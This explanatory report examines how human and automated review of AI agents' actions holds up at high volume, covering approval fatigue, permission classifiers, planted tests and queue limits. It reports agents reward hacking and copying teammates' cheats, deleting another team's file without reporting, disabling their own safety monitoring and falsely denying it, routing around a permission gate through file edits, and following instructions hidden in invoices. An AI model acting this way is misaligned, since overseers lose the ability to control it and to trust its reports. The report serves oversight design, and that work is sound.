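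By July, the new version was apparently running inside Claude Code on millions of devices, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who examined the contents of the installed program. Such wide use should expose common crashes quickly, but a rare fault or a security hole could stay hidden for years.

A translation is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program defined the right answer and the tests already existed. A company whose agent pays suppliers doesn't have a million tests to show whether £18,400 is the right amount for the packaging firm's invoice.

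### A lawyer's signature

Professions have a form of staged release, in which a document has no effect until a qualified person signs it. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York injury claim against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and cited several court decisions it had invented in a filing. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in the court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without looking up the decisions. The airline's lawyers could not find them. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and courts have since penalised other lawyers for similar filings.

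ChatGPT was used here as a chatbot, not an agent, but the review failed in the same way as the one at Société Générale. LoDuca relied on the person who had prepared the document, just as the bank's control staff relied on their trader. The opposing lawyers had a reason to look for mistakes and checked the citations against an independent source. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, so LoDuca could have done the same even close to a deadline. Known cases can't show how often a signature fails as a check, because nobody counts the invented citations that lawyers remove before filing or that no one notices.

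### Fatigue, and the loss of skill

The companies that build agents no longer defend the permission prompt as a complete safeguard. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent security in 2026, Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, each identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue by wearing reviewers down with requests or giving them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

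These companies would benefit commercially from agents that interrupt their users less, so their claims call for some caution. But they were also admitting a weakness in a control they sell, and the experiments with planted requests support their claims.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is more serious than fatigue. An overseer has to pursue their own goal, follow the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code which passes its tests is correct, and so they get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

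Mitchell and colleagues connect this with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare moment when the machine fails. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could also teach later agents that poor work is acceptable.

If they are right, some common remedies for fatigue, such as taking a break or handing over to a colleague, will not be enough. A clerk who has not matched an invoice to a purchase order by hand for two years may no longer recognise a subtle mismatch, even when rested. New staff who have only ever approved an agent's work may never have learned to recognise one.

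It is plausible that supervising agents makes people worse at finding errors, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people who used chatbots to write and study. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early research on programmers who felt distant from the code they had to review. Nobody has yet spent several years following people who supervise agents to test whether this happens. People review a growing share of agent pull requests, which suggests that some teams respond to the risk by checking more, but a team can check more even as its members' skills decline.

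### The missing measurement

No published field study appears to show how the share of bad agent actions that reviewers miss changes with their workload. Such a study would need to record, for each review, how much work was waiting, what the reviewer decided, and whether the item was bad. Yu and colleagues had the decisions and could roughly infer the workload from longer waits, but they didn't know which code was defective. Anthropic's experiment had a known bad command and a count of earlier prompts, but the testers were not doing their own work and had no queue of other people's requests to clear.

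Researchers who design approval systems have to guess how much each prompt in a session raises the chance that the next one is approved. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several policies for deciding when an agent should ask for permission, and the best policy depended on the assumed strength of this effect. A company that chooses between asking about every payment and asking only about the large ones is making the same guess, usually without writing it down.

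Companies that run agents could measure for themselves whether reviewers approve more bad requests when they are busy. Their systems already record when each request arrived and when someone approved it. They would still need to find out which approvals were wrong, either by planting harmless test errors in the queue or by having a second person carefully recheck a random sample. If a company rechecked 500 payments approved on quiet days and 500 approved on busy days, and 1% of all payments were bad, each group would contain only about five bad ones, too few to compare. Planted errors would give an answer sooner because the company could choose how many to include, but reviewers who saw them often might become more alert than usual.

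## How far does a record about human workers apply to AI agents?

Nobody has measured how reviewers of AI agents cope with growing volume, so a company has to rely largely on evidence from banks, hospitals and government offices. Much of that evidence is about reviewers, and it should still apply where the reviewer is a person who can hurry or lose interest, as patent examiners and food inspectors did. But an agent now produces the work, which makes the reviewer's job harder in some ways and easier in others.

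### Volume without hiring

A company can double an AI agent's output in an afternoon by starting a second copy. A bank that wants its staff to prepare twice as many payments usually has to recruit, which takes months. Even at Coinbase, transactions took almost five months to double.

Ten clerks hired to prepare payments can also approve one another's, so the number of payments reviewed can rise with the number prepared. More copies of an agent add no reviewers, unless the company lets AI models check each other and accepts that they may share errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists, among its safety concerns, oversight that becomes overloaded before people can intervene. The problem is probably worse for AI agents than the banks' history suggests, because bank managers had months or years to notice that the queue was growing.

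### One mistake, 160 payments

Ten copies of one model with the same instructions will often make the same mistake, whereas ten clerks make different ones. Suppose an agent misreads a supplier's new invoice template and gets 160 payments wrong in a day, and the reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of missing each error. If the misses were independent, about 16 bad payments would go out. But the payments look alike, and a reviewer who accepts the first will probably accept the rest. In the extreme case, there is a 90% chance that none goes out and a 10% chance that all 160 do. The average is still 16, but if all 160 go out at £18,400 each, they cost £2.9 million.

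A shared mistake is also easier to correct. Once somebody notices it, they know where to look for other instances, and one change to the instructions corrects every copy of the model, whereas a bank has to retrain its clerks one by one. Copies of one model therefore tend to produce fewer but larger failures.

Faults can also spread between agents that see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated.

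Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent more cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. People copy colleagues too, but seeing a colleague punished can deter them. If a company keeps rejected payments in a log that its agents read, it may find the same fault in the next batch. The rates could be much lower in an accounts department, because Vaid's agents could game visible tests, which invoices don't have.

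### Twenty-seven hours of work in one item

The items in a queue are also getting longer. The research organisation METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

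METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent takes, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Suppose an agent works four times as fast as a person, and checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand. For a task that would take a person 27 hours, the agent needs 6.75 hours and the reviewer needs 2.7. If the agent runs day and night, it produces 9.6 hours of review work a day, which is more than one reviewer can do in an eight-hour day.

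Long items also delay the short ones behind them. Suppose the clerk who spends six minutes on a payment now has one item in ten that takes 2.7 hours, and the company sends fewer items so that the clerk is still busy 75% of the time. With random arrivals, the average wait before review rises from 18 minutes to about three hours, because reviews now take longer on average and vary much more in length.

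A company also cannot easily divide a long item among several reviewers, because later steps depend on earlier ones and somebody has to follow the whole thing. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them separately. A day's supplier payments are likewise many short tasks, however large the total, so this problem matters more for software, research and legal work.

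Patent examiners are probably the best human comparison, because each application also took them many hours to review. Drug warnings and bank alerts are much smaller items.

The horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time was robust, but that errors in the estimates of human working time could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours anywhere between 12 and 62. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is messier than benchmarks. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's data on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A company would also be unlikely to assign many tasks that fail half the time. Items are getting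 longer, but those in an ordinary office queue are probably much shorter than the record horizon.

### Logs, waiting and tests

Several differences make AI agents easier to review than human workers. Investigators of a bank fraud have to piece together what people did from emails and interviews, whereas a company can record every command an agent runs. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read each tested agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions and mark any cheating. NIST searched old agent transcripts with a similar tool, and people confirmed each successful cheat it reported. Both organisations warn that their tools may have missed some cases.

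Even a complete log takes a long time to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe agent records as dense and scattered across components that may change or disappear. They also cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. A log that the agent cannot edit is still most useful for working out what happened after the fact. It helps before release only if a person or program has time to read it.

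An agent can also wait all weekend without drawing wages or becoming discouraged, and it will not press the clerk for an answer. That removes the maker's impatience, one source of pressure in the override cases, but the supplier still wants to be paid and the manager who assigned the work still wants it finished.

Automatic tests help most in software. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, programs can check code and errors surface quickly, whereas legal work needs a qualified person's judgement. Long-range plans have no right answer to compare them with, and early errors compound. METR's update shows a similar divide. METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A programmer can also usually undo a software change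 by restoring the previous version, but nobody can unsend an email to a regulator.

These advantages are greatest for code, so programmers' good results with agents may not carry over to payments or filings. Tests also make reward hacking possible, because an agent can pass one without doing the job.

### Does an agent have a trader's motive?

An agent has no bonus to earn or career to protect, so it lacks the usual reasons for hiding a loss. But developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens any behaviour that earns a high score, including cheating. InternetUA's report on Gray Swan's tests (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. A bonus based on reported profit can reward cheating in a similar way, though an agent, unlike a trader, need not expect a reward while it works.

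How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of test runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These six show the range:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
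| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Its definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Its cheating rates come from scenarios built to reveal such behaviour, so they don't predict how many of an agent's payments will be dishonest. But a company could change the number of bad items in its queue far more by switching models than a bank could by replacing a clerk.

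Instructions reduce rule-breaking by AI agents, but not enough to replace a check. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that increasingly strict warnings cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although a warning increased it in four models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in AISI's tests and then took those actions anyway.

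Much of what agents do wrong looks more like overeagerness than fraud. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports. An automatic classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and 6.0% as reward hacking, and a report could have more than one label. The closest human comparison may be the nurse who overrode a cabinet to get a job done.

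Some incidents are harder to explain that way. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported two more recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation.

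The motive may matter less to the reviewer than the false denial. Control staff at Société Générale and UBS failed because they accepted the traders' explanations, and they would have been just as wrong if the traders had believed what they said. Evidence about reviewers who trust the maker's explanation therefore applies to agents whether or not agents have anything like a motive. Evidence about deterrence, such as whether a second signature discourages theft, applies much less clearly.

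### Is an agent an insider?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026). The argument holds even if the model has no intentions. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an invoice lets an outsider use its access, just as a loyal employee does when their password is stolen.

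*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives grounds for rejecting the comparison. It uses words such as "colluding" only to describe patterns of behaviour, without implying that agents have human-like understanding, intent or moral agency. It also notes that language models are unreliable in ways that people are not, because they make up answers, lose track of long tasks and respond differently to small changes in wording. On this view, a company that monitors an agent as if it were a disgruntled employee is looking for the wrong problem, because an agent that has been working well may pay the wrong supplier after somebody rewords a template.

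Nadella's comparison works well for access and emergency stops, where the company can limit the damage without knowing the cause. It works less well for trust. A manager who has known a clerk for ten years has some idea of what the clerk would do under pressure, but an agent's next version may behave differently, so a good record with one version is weak evidence about another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra overstepped its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models did, yet the later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The two sets of tests differ, so they don't prove that the newer version is better behaved.

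A company can also repeat a test on an agent in a way it cannot with an employee. Gray Swan ran each variant of its scenarios five times. A job applicant would notice if a bank repeated the same temptation that often. It is still an open question whether cheating in such tests predicts conduct when more is at stake, though the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that it does.

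### Failures that left a record, and checks that worked

The published cases about human workers also overstate how often checks fail, because regulators investigate firms that have failed. Suppose 100 banks let a backlog grow, 20 of them clear it carelessly, and regulators penalise ten of those. Someone who reads the ten orders will find careless clearing in every one, although 80 of the 100 banks avoided it. When a clerk stops a bad payment, regulators seldom investigate, and the firm has little reason to publicise it.

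Investigators also work with hindsight. The inspectors who listed 74 warnings about one trader at Société Générale knew which trader to look for, while the bank's staff had seen those warnings among everyone else's discrepancies. An official account can therefore make a fraud look easier to spot than it was. Firms also often settle without admitting the findings, and then no court tests the regulator's account.

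The money-laundering cases are also limited as a comparison because those alerts come after the money has moved. Medicine cabinets and trading screens are closer to staged release, and they usually failed because people overrode them rather than because of a years-long backlog.

Studies of patent examiners, food inspectors and nurses are less affected by this selection because researchers looked at ordinary work, both good and bad. They are therefore a better guide to how much reviewers miss or let through. The enforcement cases are more useful for learning how managers respond.

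Evidence about agents has similar gaps. People are more likely to post about an agent that deleted their files than about one that followed instructions, and testers choose situations in which cheating is possible. Neither source shows how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, and the enforcement cases don't show this for traders either. There is no sound basis yet for saying whether a reviewer should trust agents or traders more.

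## Which changes make a review queue hold up at high volume?

If an agent prepares 160 payments a day and the clerk has time to read only 80 properly, the company has to decide which payments can go out unread or make the agent prepare fewer. It also needs a way to check whether the clerk is still reading carefully, because a short queue doesn't show that. Engineers have proposed many remedies but have measured the effects of only some.

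### Sorting by consequence

The usual first step is to sort actions by consequence and reversibility, as the UT Austin lecture does. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, uses only three tiers: some actions go ahead, some go ahead while the system notifies an operator, and some wait for approval. A company might release a repeat payment to a known account if it matches the purchase order, and hold any payment to a new account for the clerk.

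AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against relying on a language model that reads the same material as the agent to sort actions by risk, because text hidden in an invoice could cause it to wrongly rate a payment as low-risk. Fixed rules should determine the final rating.

A company can use hard blocks for the worst cases. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a command applies even when the user has turned off nearly all prompts, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who deny the most dangerous commands, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. A hard block takes none of the reviewer's time and works equally well at any volume, provided that the limit is sensible. Citigroup set its limit too high, at $2 billion for a single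 stock order.

Sorting fails if the agent can get the same result through a lower tier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling stale jobs on a shared computer. The system they tested, auto mode, let the agent edit files inside its project without a check, because programmers can usually review and reverse such edits. When the agent couldn't find the normal command for cancelling or deleting something, it often edited the file that listed the items instead. Of the 253 actions that changed anything, 93 were file edits, and 51 of those were unsafe. All the unsafe edits went through because the designers had sorted actions by the tool used rather than by their effect, though the agent wasn't trying to evade the check.

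Harm can also build up over several harmless-looking steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to refuse.

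Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
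| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The gap between the last two screens could be due to chance.

The best screen took twice as long as the simplest one, so a reviewer with no extra time could read about half as many requests. If the other half went out unread, about 63% of unsafe requests would get through, more than with the simplest screen. If a filter put 80% of the unsafe requests in the half that the reviewer read, about 39% would get through. A better approval screen therefore helps an overloaded reviewer only if the company also sends that reviewer fewer items.

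### Making the agent wait

A work limit stops the agent when too many outputs are waiting. A company can use Little's law to set the limit. If the clerk handles ten payments an hour and the company wants none to wait more than about two hours, the agent should stop when 20 are waiting. Once it reaches that limit, it can prepare payments only as fast as the clerk decides on them.

The limit doesn't get invoices paid any faster, because the backlog moves from the clerk's list to the invoices that the agent hasn't processed. But payments spend less time on the list, so fewer fail the final check before release. The limit also makes the backlog a problem for the manager who wants more output, because it idles the agent instead of leaving 400 pending payments mostly for the clerk to deal with.

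However, a clerk who hurries under such a limit gets more work, because every approval makes room for another payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum load per reviewer, which would prevent this. For the clerk, it might be 80 payments a day. The framework also suggests tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and time spent per item. The company should count the load in hours of reading, since one request can bundle many payments.

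There is little evidence on how well work limits hold up with agents. A permission prompt is in effect a work limit of one item, and many users got tired of it and turned it off. A limit on payments could fail in the same way if the manager whose work it delays can raise it.

### When nobody answers

An expiry rule sets what happens to a request that nobody reviews in time. AWS recommends passing it to a second reviewer or a manager and, if neither answers, falling back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. The UT Austin lecture adds that the system should return a blocked request with the reason, the current state and a new proposal, so the next reviewer doesn't have to start from scratch.

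Expiry rules prevent unread approvals, but they don't add capacity. If 160 payments arrive each day, the clerk reviews 80, and unreviewed requests lapse after a week, half the payments will eventually lapse. A clerk who takes the oldest first will also approve payments almost a week old. If the agent resubmits every lapsed payment, the number of requests keeps growing although the number of invoices does not. A manager who sees only the length of the queue could mistake lapsed requests for finished work, so the company should report them separately.

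Blocking can also be unsafe. If a tax filing expires in the queue, the company misses its deadline. For urgent cases, the UT Austin lecture allows an emergency route with stronger identity checks, fuller logging and a review afterwards.

Standing approvals need limits too. Many systems let a reviewer approve a type of action once, after which similar actions go ahead without review. AWS advises tying each standing approval to a specific command or resource, excluding high-risk actions, and never approving a whole type of operation without conditions. While Claude Code's auto mode is on, it ignores users' broadest standing approvals, such as one that covers every Python program.

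### An automated first reviewer

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and has since made it the default for most users. It replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Reading files and editing project files need no check, but shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, it reasons more carefully before deciding.

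The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left these out so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision, as the trader at Société Générale did with the bank's control staff. It also left out the results of the agent's commands, because hidden instructions usually arrive there. But the classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

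When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so most blocked actions never reach a person. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The published error rates vary widely with the test:

| Test of auto mode | Bad actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' real use, March | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
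| Artificial attempts to leak data, March | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Dangerous commands planted in testers' sessions, August | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, August | 7% | – |
| Ji and colleagues' vague requests, April | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses in the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.

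Human testers approved most of the planted commands. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands and that its block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted, while the testers' fell. This steady block rate is the main advantage of an automated reviewer at high volume. The testers would have added very little as a second check, because they stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

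Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the systems it was protecting, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Ji and colleagues' 81% is the only figure in the table from a fully independent study. It includes file edits that the classifier never saw. Among the actions the classifier did see, it missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their result isn't comparable with the 17%, because they chose requests in which permitted and forbidden targets looked almost alike. They also tested the classifier before Anthropic improved it. But real instructions are often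 vague, so a company should test an automated reviewer on its own requests before relying on any published rate.

A classifier that reads only a command's text can miss harm, because what the command does can depend on the project's settings. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a project's settings can make it delete the source code instead. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present Caper, a system that runs each command in a sealed environment and records what it changes. An AI reviewer then keeps or reverses the changes. In a test of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems. In a second test, 102 tasks hid the harm inside a tool that the agent had to run. Caper let through 7.8% of these, and each of the other systems let through at least 35.3%. Caper also blocked 1.0% of matching tasks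 in which the tool was harmless. Anthropic's auto mode was one of the six other systems, but Wu and colleagues ran it with a different company's model as the classifier, so their figures don't measure Anthropic's product.

Caper works because a computer can restore the files in a sealed environment, but it can't take back an email or a bank transfer. A company could still run a payment against a copy of its accounts and show the clerk the resulting balances, so the clerk would have evidence other than the payment form.

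At high volume, even a steady miss rate lets more bad actions through, and the classifier may miss the same problems as the agent. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Its customers seem to agree. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every step by hand when working on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. None of the published tests covered an agent that pays suppliers.

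### How many items should reach a person?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to argue that having a person also review everything, to catch an automated reviewer's mistakes, can let more danger through.

Turan chooses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, mostly because they are hard to judge, and labels 42 as safe and 83 as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate.

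The reviewer gets worse as the work accumulates:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action stays between 0.2 and 1. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 1 for the first 25 reviews, falls to 0.5 by the 50th, and is 0.2 from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can therefore get through because the filter never flagged it or because a tired reviewer approved it. Turan adds up both kinds of miss for each threshold and finds the escalation rate that lets the fewest dangerous actions through:

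| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a 64% escalation rate, the reviewer sees 80 actions instead of 125. If dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 36% of them in a queue of 80, compared with about 52% in a queue of 125. The lower miss rate outweighs the dangerous actions that the filter lets through.

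The result depends on the fatigue formula, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data, and no people took part in the simulation. Turan also picked and labelled the 125 actions, and other reviewers might label them differently. A language model called 45 of them safe in a "cautious" role and 87 in a "pragmatic" one. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer never errs, but Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The 64% figure is therefore not a target for a real queue.

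The testers' results support the idea that people catch less as approvals accumulate. But in Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did not judge them more carefully. If a company sends fewer items to review and its reviewers are no more careful with them, the only change is that more bad items bypass review.

The table also shows that doubling review capacity from 25 to 50, while still sending everything to the reviewer, cuts the share of danger let through to 39%. That is slightly better than the best threshold achieves with a capacity of 25, so a company that tunes its filter without adding reviewers may be missing the larger gain.

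### Is this what U.S. Bank did?

A manager at U.S. Bank could have used Turan's simulation to defend the bank's alert caps. A company that raises its threshold to protect an overworked clerk is doing much the same thing as the bank did.

A company can defend a review threshold only if someone regularly checks a sample of the items below it and the company can respond to the findings by hiring more reviewers or slowing the agent down. U.S. Bank sampled those items but did not act on the results.

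Below-threshold testing is slow when errors are rare. Suppose a filter sends the clerk half of the 160 daily payments, and that half contains 80% of the bad ones. If 1% of all payments are bad, about 0.4% of the unread half are. A second person who spends an hour a day checking ten unread payments will find a bad one about every 25 working days. A month without any findings would be weak evidence that the filter works, because a month's sample of 200 payments would contain no bad ones about 13% of the time even if the filter picked payments at random.

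A company could find errors sooner by taking most of its sample from payments just under the threshold and the rest at random from all unread payments. Only the random part protects against a kind of error that the filter doesn't recognise at all.

The company should decide in advance how it will respond to each result. For example, it might agree that if a month's random sample contains two bad payments, it will lower the threshold and reduce the agent's daily limit until there are enough reviewers for the extra work. Someone other than the manager who pays for the reviewers should make that decision. U.S. Bank did not have the option of reducing volume this way, because a bank can't reasonably ask its customers to make fewer transfers.

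### Testing the reviewers

Below-threshold testing finds errors the filter misses but doesn't measure how many the clerk misses. Airports have a well-developed method for measuring what human screeners miss. Software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. The screener learns immediately whether the item was a test and then looks at the real bag again.

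Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 such tests of 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software added a test image to 2.9% of bags. About 100 tests per screener were enough to rank them roughly, with 70% of the variation in scores reflecting real differences between them. For scores that affect someone's job, the recommended minimum is 80%, which would take about 170 tests. The scores also predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

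The figure of 100 tests holds if the images are difficult enough that screeners miss more than 10% of them on average, because very easy tests give almost everyone the same score. The study shows that the tests measure performance well, but not that they improve it. They might improve it, because they make targets less rare and give screeners feedback, a combination that reduced misses in Wolfe's laboratory experiments.

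Planted tests can also show how load affects reviewers. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, and then fell faster as the shift went on. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, screeners usually changed positions about every 20 minutes, while payment clerks often review for hours. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI, which would also help them keep their skills.

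At a rate of 2.9%, the payments clerk would get about two planted errors a day, so 100 tests would take about two months. A company that only wants to know whether hurrying does serious harm can find out sooner. If the clerk misses 10% of errors on quiet days and 50% on busy days, about 20 planted errors from each kind of day would probably be enough to show the difference. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 from each.

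A planted payment must never reach the bank, whatever the clerk decides. Anthropic's experiment ensured this by changing only the prompt text. The company should also count the good payments the clerk holds, or a clerk could get a perfect score by holding anything unusual. Clerks may also learn what the tests look like, and planted errors reveal only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant.

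Repeat review can find other kinds of errors. A second person rechecks a sample of approved payments with plenty of time and without knowing who approved them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a version that uses old cases. Reviewers first establish the right answers without time pressure, and the company then puts the same cases into the queue at its normal load. The difference between the two sets of results shows how many known errors the queue misses under pressure.

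The time a reviewer spends on each decision is the easiest measure to collect, because the system already records it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend watching how a reviewer's approval rate changes with fatigue. Neither measure shows whether a decision was right, and a clerk who knows about the timer can leave a payment open while doing something else. Very short times are more informative, since nobody can compare an invoice, a purchase order and a bank account number in four seconds.
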